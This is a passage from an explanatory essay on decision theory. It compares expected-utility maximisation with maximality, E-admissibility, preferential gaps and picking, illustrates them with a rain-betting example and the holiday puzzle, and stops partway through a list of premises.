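# Permissible options, preferential gaps and default actions as alternatives to maximising expected utility

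## Expected utility, its rivals, and the complaint against them

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what their options will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns a number (a utility) to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed many alternative rules, a good number of which do not name a best option. Some only sort options into permissible and impermissible ones. Others let the agent leave two options unranked (a preferential gap), or have it fall back on a default action, such as keeping what it already has, when its preferences do not settle the matter. Critics doubt that talk of permissible options, preferential gaps and default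 actions means anything definite.

### Preference and expected utility

Expected utility theory starts from comparisons between two options. A ≿ B means that an agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B if A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. It is indifferent if both hold, meaning that it judges the two equally good. The completeness condition rules out the remaining case, in which neither holds, so the agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A second condition, transitivity, requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The usual defence is that an agent with circular preferences will trade its way round the circle, pay a little at one of the steps, and end up with what it started with, minus the payment.

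Whether completeness is plausible depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to take something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead think of a preference as a judgement that explains choice, and an agent may lack such a judgement. For example, someone can, without making a mistake, have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. Many decision theorists accept this and require only that the missing comparisons can be filled in without violating the other conditions, especially transitivity. A ranking that fills them in is called a completion.

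The numbers come from preferences over lotteries. Take someone who would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the intervals are not. With utilities u in hand, and a probability p(s) for each state s that the world might be in, the expected utility of an option X is

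EU(X) = Σ p(s) · u(X in s), summed over all the states s.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence ranks lotteries exactly as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Buchak, in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. On the narrow reading, the agent already has a utility function and must maximise its expectation. On the wide reading, there must only be some utility function whose expectation the agent maximises, so an agent could comply without ever having thought about utilities.

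### Beliefs without a single probability

Calculating expected utility requires a probability for every relevant event, and agents often have nothing so exact. Someone might give a probability of 0.75 that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, but it is hard to say why the number should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). It is harder still to give an exact probability in an example from Elga (2010), where a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, nevertheless concludes that perfectly rational agents always have perfectly sharp probabilities.

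Those who disagree with Elga represent such a state of belief by a set of probability functions, roughly one for each opinion that the evidence leaves open. The agent does not weight these functions by how likely each is to be correct. Doing so would average them into one ordinary probability function, and the agent has no grounds for choosing the weights.

With a set of probability functions, an option has one expected utility for each function in the set, and which option has the highest may depend on the function. Under the rule called maximality, the agent prefers A to B if and only if A has the higher expected utility on every function in the set. An option is permissible if the agent prefers no other available option to it. So A is permissible if, for every other available option B, A has at least as high an expected utility as B on some function in the set. That function may be different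 for each B.

A stricter rule uses the same probability for every comparison. An option is E-admissible, a term Isaac Levi introduced in 1974, if it has at least as much expected utility as every rival on some single probability in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) credits maximality for sets of probabilities to Peter Walley's work of 1991. It notes that every E-admissible option passes the maximality test, but some options that pass are not E-admissible. If the set has only one member, both rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

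### A bet on rain

The following example applies these definitions. An agent thinks the probability of rain tomorrow could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and cannot narrow this down. It may face some or all of the options below. Payoffs are in units of utility, so they already account for attitudes to risk in money.

| Option | If it rains | If it is dry | EU at 0.4 | EU at 0.5 | EU at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
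| A, a bet on rain | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B, a bet on dry weather | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C, a sure payment | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| M, a fair coin toss between A and B | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A+, which is A with 0.5 added | 10.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B+, which is B with 0.5 added | 0.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Suppose the menu is A, B and C. A does better than B if the probability of rain is above 0.5 and worse if it is below, so the agent prefers neither. C does better than A below 0.45 and worse above it, and better than B only above 0.55. No option beats another across the whole range of probabilities, so all three are permissible under maximality.

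C is an odd member of this list, though. For C to be the best of the three, the probability of rain would have to be both below 0.45 and above 0.55. Whatever the probability, the better of A and B is worth at least 5, while C is worth 4.5. So C is permissible under maximality, which compares options in pairs, but it is not E-admissible, because no single probability of rain makes it the best option.

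If M is added to the options, the agent prefers it to C, because M is worth 5 at every probability in the range. This rules out C and leaves A, B and M. Whether the agent may take the sure payment therefore depends on whether it may toss a coin, and an agent that has a coin usually may.

A+ is better than A whatever the weather, so A is impermissible on any menu that includes A+. But B still does better than A+ if the probability of rain is below 0.475, so the extra half unit does not make the agent prefer A+ to B. It would have done so if the agent had been indifferent between A and B. A+ and C tie when that probability is 0.4, and A+ is ahead everywhere else, which is not quite enough for a preference on the strict wording above.

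An even laxer rule excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below some rival's lowest. It would permit A even when A+ is available, because A could be worth as much as 6 and A+ as little as 4.5. An agent following this rule could turn down an extra half unit of utility and get nothing in return, which is a good reason to treat maximality as the permissive rule worth debating.

### The complaint

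In July 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, put a question to the readers of LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* he set out maximality much as above and asked anyone who rejected it, or who rejected imprecise probabilities to begin with, to explain why. (He has since argued at more length, in *Should you go with your best guess*, that an agent need not always have a best guess.)

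In one of the milder replies, a respondent preferred to keep a single probability and attach notes about how easily it would change. For example, one might assign a probability of 0.8 and note an even chance that eight hours of research would shift the odds by a factor of two. DiGiovanni agreed that such notes record how resilient a belief is, but thought that they don't address the case he had in mind, in which one does not know what the notes should contain either.

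Another, more hostile reply led to a long exchange. The critic held that theorems about coherent choice point towards expected utility and that nothing comparable points towards the alternatives. The critic called default actions, permissibility and preferential gaps "unnatural/unprincipled/confused", and could not imagine what they could mean in practice that would make a rule useful. The exchange mixes several objections, which need to be separated because an answer to one may not address another.

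One objection is that these notions do not translate into actions. In the ordinary theory, preference has a fairly concrete link to behaviour. An agent that prefers A to B will take A, and will pay a little to swap B for A, whereas an indifferent agent will pay nothing. But if A, B and C are all permissible, an agent acts permissibly whether it always bets on rain, takes the sure payment out of caution, or rolls a die. The critic asked how the agent chooses among permissible actions, and suggested that it might default to whichever option had the highest probability in its own prior over what it would do.

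DiGiovanni replied that maximality makes no mention of defaults, and that he found permissibility quite principled. He calls an option permissible if he has not yet found a reason to rule it out. If several options survive, he looks for further principles of rational choice to narrow them down, and when he runs out of principles he just picks. On his view, a maximiser of expected utility does the same thing, but usually has only one option left. This explains how he deliberates, but does not yet answer the critic's other question, about what an onlooker would see.

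The critic had a different complaint about rules that do guide action. The critic thought that some of them, including one the critic ascribed to the philosophers Thornley and Petersen, amount to "act consistently with being an expected utility maximizer", which would achieve little if the aim was an agent that behaves differently. The rain example shows why someone might think so. An agent with the full range from 0.4 to 0.6 bets on rain, and so does an expected utility maximiser who is sure the probability is 0.55. Nobody could tell from this one bet that the first agent's beliefs are imprecise.

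DiGiovanni did not deny that such choices can fit expected utility after the fact, but he argued that this is no use beforehand because it does not tell an agent which probability to adopt. He gave two other rules for imprecise beliefs as examples. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities is highest. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. He claimed that each rule picks what an expected-utility maximiser would pick on some probability in the set.

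The critic answered with a case that has the same structure as the menu A, B and C. Maximin selects C there, because C is worth 4.5 at worst and each bet is worth 4 at worst. Minimax regret also selects C, because C can fall short of the best option by at most 1.5 and each bet by 2. Yet C is not best at any probability. DiGiovanni then explained that he had assumed that the agent can randomise and that the set has no holes. Under those assumptions M is available, both rules select M instead of C, and M ties for best at exactly 0.5. The critic accepted this for a single choice but denied that it holds for a ranking of all the options or for a series of decisions. Neither ended up defending the claim that all rules for imprecise beliefs reduce to expected utility. They disagreed about how much of the behaviour reduces to it, and about whether that matters.

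The remaining charge is that rules which really do depart from expected utility permit nearly everything or lead the agent to dominated choices. On the first point, the critic argued that if maximality is to let an agent know much less about the probabilities, the set of probabilities has to be wide, and a wide set rules out hardly anything. For example, let the probability of rain lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and offer the agent a choice between bet A and a sure 9.9. A remains permissible because it is worth 10 if rain is certain, although it pays at most 0.1 more than the sure payment and may pay nothing. With the original range, any sure payment above 6 would have excluded A.

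*A note against the maximality rule*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the charge with a more realistic case. Someone puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65, and must decide whether to support a pause, oppose it, or do neither. Maximality permits all three. The note adds that maximality uses only the ends of the range and ignores everything in between. That is correct for comparisons between two options whose expected utilities change linearly with the probability. In the rain example, the rule would give the same verdicts if the agent considered only 0.4 and 0.6.

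The note goes too far in adding that, wherever the members of the set disagree, the result is the same as for an agent with exactly even odds. An agent at even odds would refuse C, since it values either bet at 5, whereas maximality allows C if M is unavailable. "Nearly everything" also needs qualifying, because M is better than C by half a unit whatever the weather, and so excludes C however wide the range is. The rule cannot settle comparisons in which the disputed probability determines which option is better, and for some decisions those are most of the comparisons that matter.

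DiGiovanni had such decisions in mind. He conceded that it is strange and disturbing if almost every action is permissible, but he blamed this on the ambition to do what is impartially best for the whole long-term future, not on imprecise beliefs. He thought our intuitions about what such an unusual project should recommend are no guide to what we should believe. This reply has some force for decisions about the far future, but less for a choice between a sure 9.9 and a bet on the weather, where the agent's values are ordinary.

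Elga's argument illustrates the other half of the charge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. On its own, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so maximality applied to each offer in turn permits the agent to refuse it. But an agent who refuses both passes up the sure gain of 5 from taking the pair. Elga at first held that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged in an erratum that a certain kind of rule does.

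These objections cannot all be true of the same rule. If "permissible" has no consequences for action, it cannot lead anyone into a dominated choice, and a rule that always matches expected utility does not permit nearly everything. The objections are better seen as challenging anyone who proposes such a rule to explain how the agent gets from the permissible options to an act, and then to show that the completed rule is neither equivalent to expected utility nor worse than it.

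### What a decision rule is for

Partway through the exchange, the critic admitted to conflating the question of how an agent behaves with the question of how it thinks. The distinction matters beyond this exchange, because people use decision theory for different purposes. Buchak's review (2009) of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, lists three: explaining and predicting behaviour, guiding an agent that is deciding what to do, and assessing whether it chose rationally. Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can serve all three. Buchak finds this mostly convincing, but is less persuaded by his further conclusion that the theory therefore cannot serve any of them. One of his examples is that if preferences are defined as whatever choices reveal, completeness is automatic, but preferences can no longer explain why the agent chose as it did.

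If the notions do not translate into actions, as the complaint says, they are nearly useless for describing behaviour. A preferential gap that never affects what the agent does has no place in a description of what it does. Redundancy is nearly as bad, since a description with one probability fits the same choices as one with a set of probabilities and is simpler. And a rule that permits A, B and C does not predict which of them the agent will take.

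An agent that is still deliberating has less reason to worry about redundancy. It does not have the 0.55 that an observer may later ascribe to it, and learning that its choice will fit some probability does not help it choose. The critic replied that the theorems still give some reason to organise one's thinking around coherent numbers, as one might do a rough Bayesian calculation to diagnose an illness. Excessive permission is the more pressing problem for such an agent, because it wants to know what to do and learns that it may do almost anything.

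A standard of rationality has the more modest task of separating defensible choices from indefensible ones. It can leave open whether to take A or B, provided both are defensible, and it need not predict which one the agent will choose. It should be judged by whether its verdicts are correct, and the relevant test cases are those like Elga's, where an agent refuses two bets, each refusal permissible on its own, and is certain to be worse off than if it had accepted both.

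## Permissible options: what calling an option permissible rules out

Suppose the agent from the rain example must choose between a bet on rain (A), the same bet with half a unit added (A+), and a bet on dry weather (B). Maximality excludes A and permits the other two. Neither A+ nor B is mandatory, since an option is mandatory only when it is the only permissible one. If the agent takes B, that is a further fact about the agent, which the rule does not determine.

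Economists use a choice function to distinguish permissible options from mandatory and chosen ones. The function assigns to each menu of options a choice set containing those the rule permits. In expected utility theory, the choice set usually has a single member, which makes the three ideas easy to confuse, because the permissible option is then also mandatory and, if the agent complies, chosen.

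An onlooker who knows only that B is in the choice set cannot tell whether the agent will take it, but if A is not in the set, the onlooker knows that an agent who follows the rule never takes A from that menu. This partly answers the critic who asked how permissibility affects what an agent does, because we can now name things the agent will not do. It is harder to say which options are ruled out and how the agent chooses among the rest.

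### Optimal and maximal options

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) used the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options. A rational agent that could act only on a complete ranking would often be unable to choose, so Sen requires only that it choose a maximal option, rather than an optimal one. An option is optimal if the agent finds it at least as good as every other option on the menu. It is maximal if the agent strictly prefers none of the others to it.

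Every optimal option is maximal. If preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because if no other option is preferred to it, it must be at least as good as each of them. Without completeness, a maximal option may not be optimal. On the menu A, B and C (the sure payment of 4.5), no option is optimal, because A does worse than B if the probability of rain is 0.4, B does worse than A if it is 0.6, and C does worse than B if it is 0.4. All three are still maximal. If preferences are transitive, every finite menu has at least one maximal option, even when none is optimal.

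The philosopher Seamus Bradley adds in *Pick the sugar* that maximality and optimality differ only on menus with no optimal option. If a menu has an optimal option X, every maximal option Z is also optimal. X is at least as good as Z. Because Z is maximal, the agent does not prefer X to Z, so Z must be at least as good as X. By transitivity, Z is at least as good as everything else on the menu.

The tie between A+ and C at a probability of 0.4 is an exception. On a menu of those two, A+ is optimal, but the agent does not prefer it to C under the strict definition of preference, so C is maximal without being optimal. A slightly weaker definition of strict preference (at least as high on every function and higher on some) would exclude C. The choice between these definitions has no philosophical importance, but someone programming the rule would have to make it.

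### What the verdict could mean

In the minimal sense, an option is permissible if it belongs to the choice set of some specified rule. This definition clearly forbids every option outside the set, but it doesn't explain why the agent should care about the rule. A second rule, a tiebreaker, then selects from the choice set, perhaps by lottery or by a default such as keeping what one already holds. The critic in the LessWrong exchange wanted to assess the rule and the tiebreaker together, because only together do they determine what the agent does. That is fair when describing behaviour, but the distinction is still useful because two agents with the same choice sets and different tiebreakers violate the rule in exactly the same circumstances.

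DiGiovanni's answer is that an option is permissible until he finds a reason to rule it out, so what is permissible depends on how far the agent has got in deliberating. A permissible option can become impermissible because the agent thinks of another principle, even if the available options and the agent's preferences stay the same. This is an awkward standard for someone judging the agent, but a sensible one for the agent to keep track of.

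*Should you go with your best guess* suggests two places to look for the further principles by which the agent then selects. One is moral views other than the impartial weighing of all consequences, such as a duty to address ongoing atrocities, which might favour work against factory farming. The other is reflection on how to decide at all, just as someone who joins a poker game without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is, should ask questions before calculating expected winnings.

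A commenter on that post proposed a further tiebreaker, maximising expected value within some narrower domain where the estimates are steadier. DiGiovanni thought this unmotivated unless there is a reason besides convenience to choose that domain. Caring about particular people would qualify, because it is an independent reason to attend to what happens to them. This requirement limits which further principles are acceptable, but he doesn't guarantee that they will leave only one option.

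DiGiovanni deliberates because he has more than one option left and wants more guidance, without having calculated that deliberating has the highest expected utility. One might object that deliberating is just another act, so an agent who deliberates shows that it prefers to deliberate. DiGiovanni was prepared to accept that as a model, but not as an account of what he is doing.

In ordinary speech, a permissible option is usually one that nobody could fairly criticise the agent for choosing. The critic admitted to using a notion like this when buying two different meals to share with a friend. The critic tells the friend that either is fine, but probably just has a weaker preference than the friend does. That explanation seems right for the meals. It does not fit the bets on rain and dry weather, because there the agent is not politely holding back a slight preference.

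Which choices this reading rules out depends on which criticisms are fair. The clearest fair criticism is that the agent passed over an option it prefers. If that were the only one, the options beyond criticism would be exactly the maximal ones. The reading doesn't restrict how the agent selects among permissible options, so if betting on rain is permissible, an agent that always does so because its grandfather did is not open to criticism for that reason.

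The philosopher Susanna Rinard proposed in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) that it can be indeterminate whether an option is permissible. An option is determinately permissible if it has the highest expected utility on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it has the highest on none of them. If it has the highest on some functions but not others, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is permissible. It would then be wrong to say either that the agent may bet on rain or that it may not.

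This is a natural view of an agent whose beliefs are indeterminate, but it makes it harder for the agent to choose what to do. If the only options are A and B, each option's permissibility is indeterminate, and the agent must decide whether that is good enough to act on. If it is, the agent behaves just like one that treats both options as permissible, and the two agents differ only in what a judge can say about their choices afterwards. If it isn't, the agent has no acceptable option.

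Some philosophers think that an agent with indeterminate preferences changes its attitudes in choosing. As Bradley presents their views, Sarah Moss says the agent identifies with one completion of its preferences and does what is best according to it, while J. R. G. Williams says the decision itself removes the completions on which the chosen option is not best. Bradley thinks this gives choices too much influence over attitudes. The rain example supports his objection because the completions there are probabilities. By betting on rain, the agent would discard every probability of rain below one half without any new evidence about the weather.

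### Whether the agent may take the sure payment

The sure payment C in the rain example passes maximality but is not E-admissible. Suppose the size of the payment varies while the probability of rain stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Both rules exclude a payment below 4, and both permit a payment of 5 to 6 alongside the two bets. Only maximality permits a payment of at least 4 but less than 5.

Widening the range to run from 0 to 1 lowers the smallest sure payment that maximality permits to 0. E-admissibility still requires at least 5, because the better of the two bets is worth at least 5 at every probability.

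Bradley thinks that a decision theory should at least allow for taking C. He calls such options "determinately second best", meaning that on every completion some other option is better, but never by much. Bradley points out that an agent attracted to such options need not be averse to risk, since it might accept any fair gamble at known odds and still be wary of unknown odds.

The objection to C is that it isn't the best option on any view of the weather. C therefore fails if the agent aims to act on some defensible view, but it is the best of the three if the agent aims to avoid doing badly on any defensible view. The case for C is weaker if the agent has a coin, since tossing it to choose between A and B gives better protection.

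The rules also differ in whether the middle of the range affects which options they permit. Suppose C pays 5.5 and the agent considers only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. C is then not E-admissible, because B is worth 6 at 0.4 and A is worth 6 at 0.6. If the agent also considers the probabilities in between, C becomes E-admissible, because it is best between 0.45 and 0.55. Maximality permits C in both cases. *A note against the maximality rule* objects that maximality uses only the ends of the range, and this objection does not apply to E-admissibility.

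The table gives the verdicts on four menus, with C back at 4.5 and the full range from 0.4 to 0.6. M is the coin toss.

| Menu | Optimal | Permissible under maximality | E-admissible | Rinard's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | A, B, C | A, B | A and B indeterminate, C impermissible |
| A, A+, B | none | A+, B | A+, B | A+ and B indeterminate, A impermissible |
| C, M | M | M | M | M permissible, C impermissible |
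| A+, C | A+ | A+, C | A+, C | A+ permissible, C indeterminate |

The last line depends on the tie at 0.4, which is enough to make C E-admissible.

### The holiday puzzle

DiGiovanni proposes a rule in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* under which any maximal option is permissible. Bradley argues that this principle is false, and his main evidence is a puzzle that the philosopher Brian Hedden introduced in 2015.

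A traveller has to choose between a safari and a scuba-diving holiday and cannot compare them. Adding $50 to either one would not make the traveller prefer it. On Monday there are two boxes, one with the safari tickets and one with the scuba tickets, and the traveller puts $50 into one of them. On Tuesday the traveller takes one box. The traveller knows all this in advance and forgets nothing.

If the traveller puts the $50 in with the safari tickets on Monday, Tuesday's options are the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it. The traveller prefers neither to the other, so both are maximal and, by the principle, permissible. But a traveller who then takes the scuba tickets gets the holiday without the $50, and could have had the same holiday with $50 by putting the money in the scuba box on Monday.

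That looks like a mistake. If it is, three claims cannot all be true: that rational preferences can be incomplete, that any maximal option is permissible, and that taking the bare box is impermissible. In Bradley's survey, Hedden seems to accept that taking the bare box is permissible, since he holds that rationality concerns only an agent's state of mind at a single time. Martin Peterson and Elga reject incomplete preferences. Bradley rejects the claim that any maximal option is permissible and keeps the other two.

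Replacing maximality with E-admissibility would not help. In a version with weather bets, the agent adds half a unit to one of the two bets on Monday and takes a bet on Tuesday. If it improves A, the bet on rain, it chooses on Tuesday between A+ and B. B is still best at the lower probabilities of rain, so B is E-admissible. The agent may then end up with B when it could have had B+ by improving B instead.

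Bradley explains what goes wrong by imagining avatars, each a fully opinionated version of the agent. On Monday the avatars disagree about which box should get the money, but they all reject the plan of putting it in one box and taking the other. The agent then puts the money in the safari box. The avatars who wanted it in the scuba box can no longer get their first choice, and some of them rank the scuba holiday without the money second. On Tuesday those avatars favour taking the scuba box, so the avatars no longer all reject taking the box without the money.

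An obvious remedy is to make a plan on Monday and stick to it. Elga objects that someone who faced Tuesday's choice without that history would be free to take either box, and he does not see why an old plan should change what is rational when present preferences are the same. Bradley wants a solution that respects this worry. He keeps the rules that optimal options are permissible and that non-maximal options are impermissible, but he thinks preferences do not determine whether options that are maximal but not optimal are permissible.

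Something else must then guide the agent, and Bradley proposes commitment. Asserting a sentence commits the speaker to its logical consequences, even ones the speaker hasn't thought of. Similarly, putting the money in the safari box commits the traveller to later selections consistent with that choice. On Tuesday the traveller has to take some box, so a commitment too weak to outweigh a preference can still settle which one. A policy of honouring such commitments is worthwhile, much as regular exercise is, even though no single Tuesday's exercise matters very much.

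This gives permissibility an effect on behaviour, because an agent that follows the policy will not take the box it left bare. But anyone who agreed with Elga that Monday should not matter may feel that Bradley's account still depends on the past, just at a different point. Bradley answers that the requirement to ignore the past applies to choosing, and that the traveller on Tuesday is not strictly choosing.

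Bradley also leaves open whether the favoured box is obligatory, merely more rational, or recommended. If it is only recommended, taking the bare box is not quite impermissible, which weakens the claim he set out to save. His argument that an agent can always keep its selections consistent in this way also has a gap. He makes it for cases in which every maximal option is best for some avatar, but the sure payment C, which is the sort of option he wanted to allow for, is best for none.

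### Picking

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the distinction that Bradley relies on. To choose, in their sense, is to take an option for a reason that favours it over the others. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to take one but no reason to prefer any particular can, so the shopper picks. A rational Buridan's ass, standing between two equally good bales of hay, would also pick, because eating either bale is better than starving.

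An agent that maximises expected utility also has to pick when options tie, so the critic can't object to picking as such. It might even pick without a tie, if it judged that more thought wasn't worth the effort. The difference is in how much an agent may lose by picking. An agent who is sure that the probability of rain is 0.5 values A and B equally, and by its own estimate loses nothing by taking either. An agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 may lose 2 units of expected utility by taking B if the right figure is 0.6, and the same amount by taking A if it is 0.4.

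Payments for switching show the same thing. An agent who is sure the probability is 0.5 will pay nothing to swap one bet for the other. An agent who is sure it is 0.55 will pay up to 1 unit to swap B for A, and will never pay for the reverse. Under maximality, an agent holding either bet may pay up to 2 units to swap it for the other, or may refuse. It has to swap only if someone offers it more than 2 units to do so.

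The critic found this hard to swallow. If the agent would pay to switch from one permissible option to another, it seems unnatural to say that it has no preference between them. The reply depends on the pattern of payments. If the agent is willing to pay in either direction, no single payment reveals an ordering. (It had better not pay in both directions one after the other, since it would be 4 units down and back with the bet it started with.)

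If an agent reliably pays to switch from B to A and never the reverse, the critic is right that it prefers A in any ordinary sense. DiGiovanni can agree, because *Should you go with your best guess* separates which option has better total consequences from which is best overall. B may be permissible as far as consequences go, while a promise or a moral constraint makes the agent prefer A. "Permissible" is then short for "permissible as far as consequences go", and an agent will often pay to switch between options that are permissible in that limited sense.

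Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's picker has no reasons left for choosing one option over another, and philosophers usually regard picking as neither rational nor irrational. Bradley thinks this is right for ties but wrong for options the agent cannot rank, because one way of picking in the holiday puzzle wastes $50. He borrows Ruth Chang's idea that an agent whose given reasons run out can create a reason by an act of will, and adds that others may criticise how the agent exercises its will. Up to 2 units are at stake in the rain example, so the agent's way of picking may be open to criticism there.

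### When nearly everything is permissible

Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), considered what maximality implies for someone who wants to do the most good, counting effects on everyone at all times. *Should you go with your best guess* summarises his main comparison, between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Most people who compare charities by results think the first is far better. But bednets may increase population growth, and a larger population could strain natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals, speed up innovation and raise economic growth. Each of these has further effects, including on the risk of human extinction. Make-a-Wish does more good on some plausible ways of weighing these effects, so maximality permits giving to either.

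Suppose the known benefits favour the bednets by k, and the long-run difference between the two donations lies anywhere between −d and +d, depending on the probability function. The agent prefers the bednets only if k is greater than d. However many lives the nets save, k is finite and fairly modest, while d includes the fate of everyone who will ever live. Research into the more tractable effects may not help, because it can shrink d considerably and still leave it larger than k.

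The critic in the LessWrong exchange thought that other decision rules have similar defects. Maximin, the worst-case rule, becomes useless once the set is wide enough to express serious ignorance, because every option looks catastrophic on some function, so the agent just chooses the least catastrophic one. Someone who resolves to take only actions that are unlikely to do harm, whatever the world is like, will find no such actions.

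The comparison is apt in one respect, because the verdicts of both rules can depend on whether the set includes a single extreme function. Otherwise, the rules fail in different ways. Suppose the probability of rain can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and an agent must choose between bet A and a sure 0.01. Maximin requires the agent to take the 0.01 because A might be worth nothing, and this is bad advice. Maximality permits either choice, so it doesn't help the agent decide.

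DiGiovanni's replies in *Should you go with your best guess* begin with ordinary aims, such as avoiding injury. No plausible probability function makes wandering blindly in the road safer than walking on the pavement, so maximality forbids wandering in the road for somebody with that aim. This gives some support to his view that the impartial goal is at fault. The permissiveness comes from the combination of the rule, the goal and the width of the set of probability functions, and a modest goal with a set of modest width gives sensible results.

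DiGiovanni's point that intuitions about guidance should not shape beliefs applies to the charities too. Someone who narrows their set of probabilities because they are convinced that bednets are the better donation is deriving an estimate of long-run effects from a moral intuition. When the critic called the permissiveness a disaster, DiGiovanni answered that this assumes a consequentialist in such deep uncertainty has some idea of what to do, which is the point in dispute. This is a persuasive defence of wide sets of probabilities but a weaker defence of maximality, because one can believe that the evidence supports a wide set and still think that a decision rule should draw more guidance from it. DiGiovanni mentions minimax regret and hedging as possibilities worth study.

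His remaining reply is that options not ruled out on consequentialist grounds may be ruled out on others. This is true, but it will disappoint those who raised the charge, since they wanted to know which donation does more good. DiGiovanni also thinks the reply is limited, because a duty to address atrocities does not require anyone to act if, for all they know, acting could as easily make future atrocities worse.

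Much therefore depends on how wide the set should be. Lewis objects to wide ranges by citing forecasting tournaments, where people who give precise probabilities for geopolitical events do better than chance, even on hard questions. This suggests that precise guesses contain information that a wide range would discard. DiGiovanni replies that giving a range is not the same as guessing at random, and that success in geopolitics says little about the far future. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance about five years out. DiGiovanni favours ranges that narrow as evidence accumulates, and he denies that the only choice is between one number and an absurdly wide interval.

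Another suggestion is to average the probabilities. In a discussion headed *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a commenter considers a snow forecast that gives a low figure of 10 per cent and a high figure of 40 per cent. The commenter thinks the forecaster should have combined these into one probability or stated the conditions under which each holds, and that a reader with no view about those conditions should weigh the two equally and arrive at 25 per cent. The reply was that this criticises imprecise probabilities rather than maximality, and that someone with imprecise beliefs still needs a rule for acting on them.

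Equal weighting is also not fully neutral, because the result depends on which quantity is weighted equally. *Should you go with your best guess* uses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of between 0 and 1. The chance that a cube's side is at most 1/2 is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no obvious reason to weight lengths equally rather than areas.

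*A note against the maximality rule* suggests that a defender could present the rule as a principle of caution that permits an action only if the most pessimistic plausible case for it is better than the most optimistic plausible case for any alternative. But this is a different and worse rule. If the only options are A and A+, it permits neither, because the ranges of their expected utilities overlap, even though A+ is better whatever the weather. Maximality avoids this because it compares the two options at the same probability.

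A milder repair would ignore a thin margin at each end of the range, since the endpoints are vague anyway. That would settle an occasional tie, such as the one between A+ and C at 0.4. It would not settle the choice between A and B, because their ranking reverses at 0.5, in the middle of the range. The note's example of a pause in AI development has a range from 0.45 to 0.65. If the break-even point is 0.5, the agent would have to cut more than 0.05 from each end, over half the range in total, before maximality favoured a pause.

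*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a more ambitious proposal based on the same vagueness. It argues that because there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, maximality is not a complete account of justification, even for choices based purely on outcomes. One option could be better justified than another although maximality permits both. A commenter objected that nobody had claimed maximality was a complete account. The essay's reply accepts other grounds for acting, such as duties, but disputes that maximality covers everything relevant to comparing outcomes impartially.

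The agent can favour one bet over the other on these lines only if it treats some probabilities of rain as better supported than others. Where the evidence does support some better than others, maximality makes no use of that, and the complaint is a good one. DiGiovanni answers that in the hard cases the agent has no settled way of weighting the probabilities in its set either. If it has no view on whether 0.45 is better supported than 0.55, it can't use degrees of justification to choose between A and B.

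## Preferential gaps and how they differ from indifference, ignorance and vagueness

An agent that prefers neither of two options is either indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. If those are the only options, the agent may take either one in both cases, so its choice doesn't reveal which attitude it has. Any improvement to one option, however small, turns indifference into a preference, but a gap may remain, as with the extra half unit in the rain example.

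### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use this test to argue that gaps exist. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, ask whether St Paul's Cathedral or the Eiffel Tower is more impressive. Neither seems more impressive than the other. But if they were equally impressive, a tiny improvement to St Paul's would make it more impressive than the Eiffel Tower, which also seems wrong.

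Put in terms of preferences, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. The agent prefers A+ to A.
3. The agent does not prefer A+ to B.
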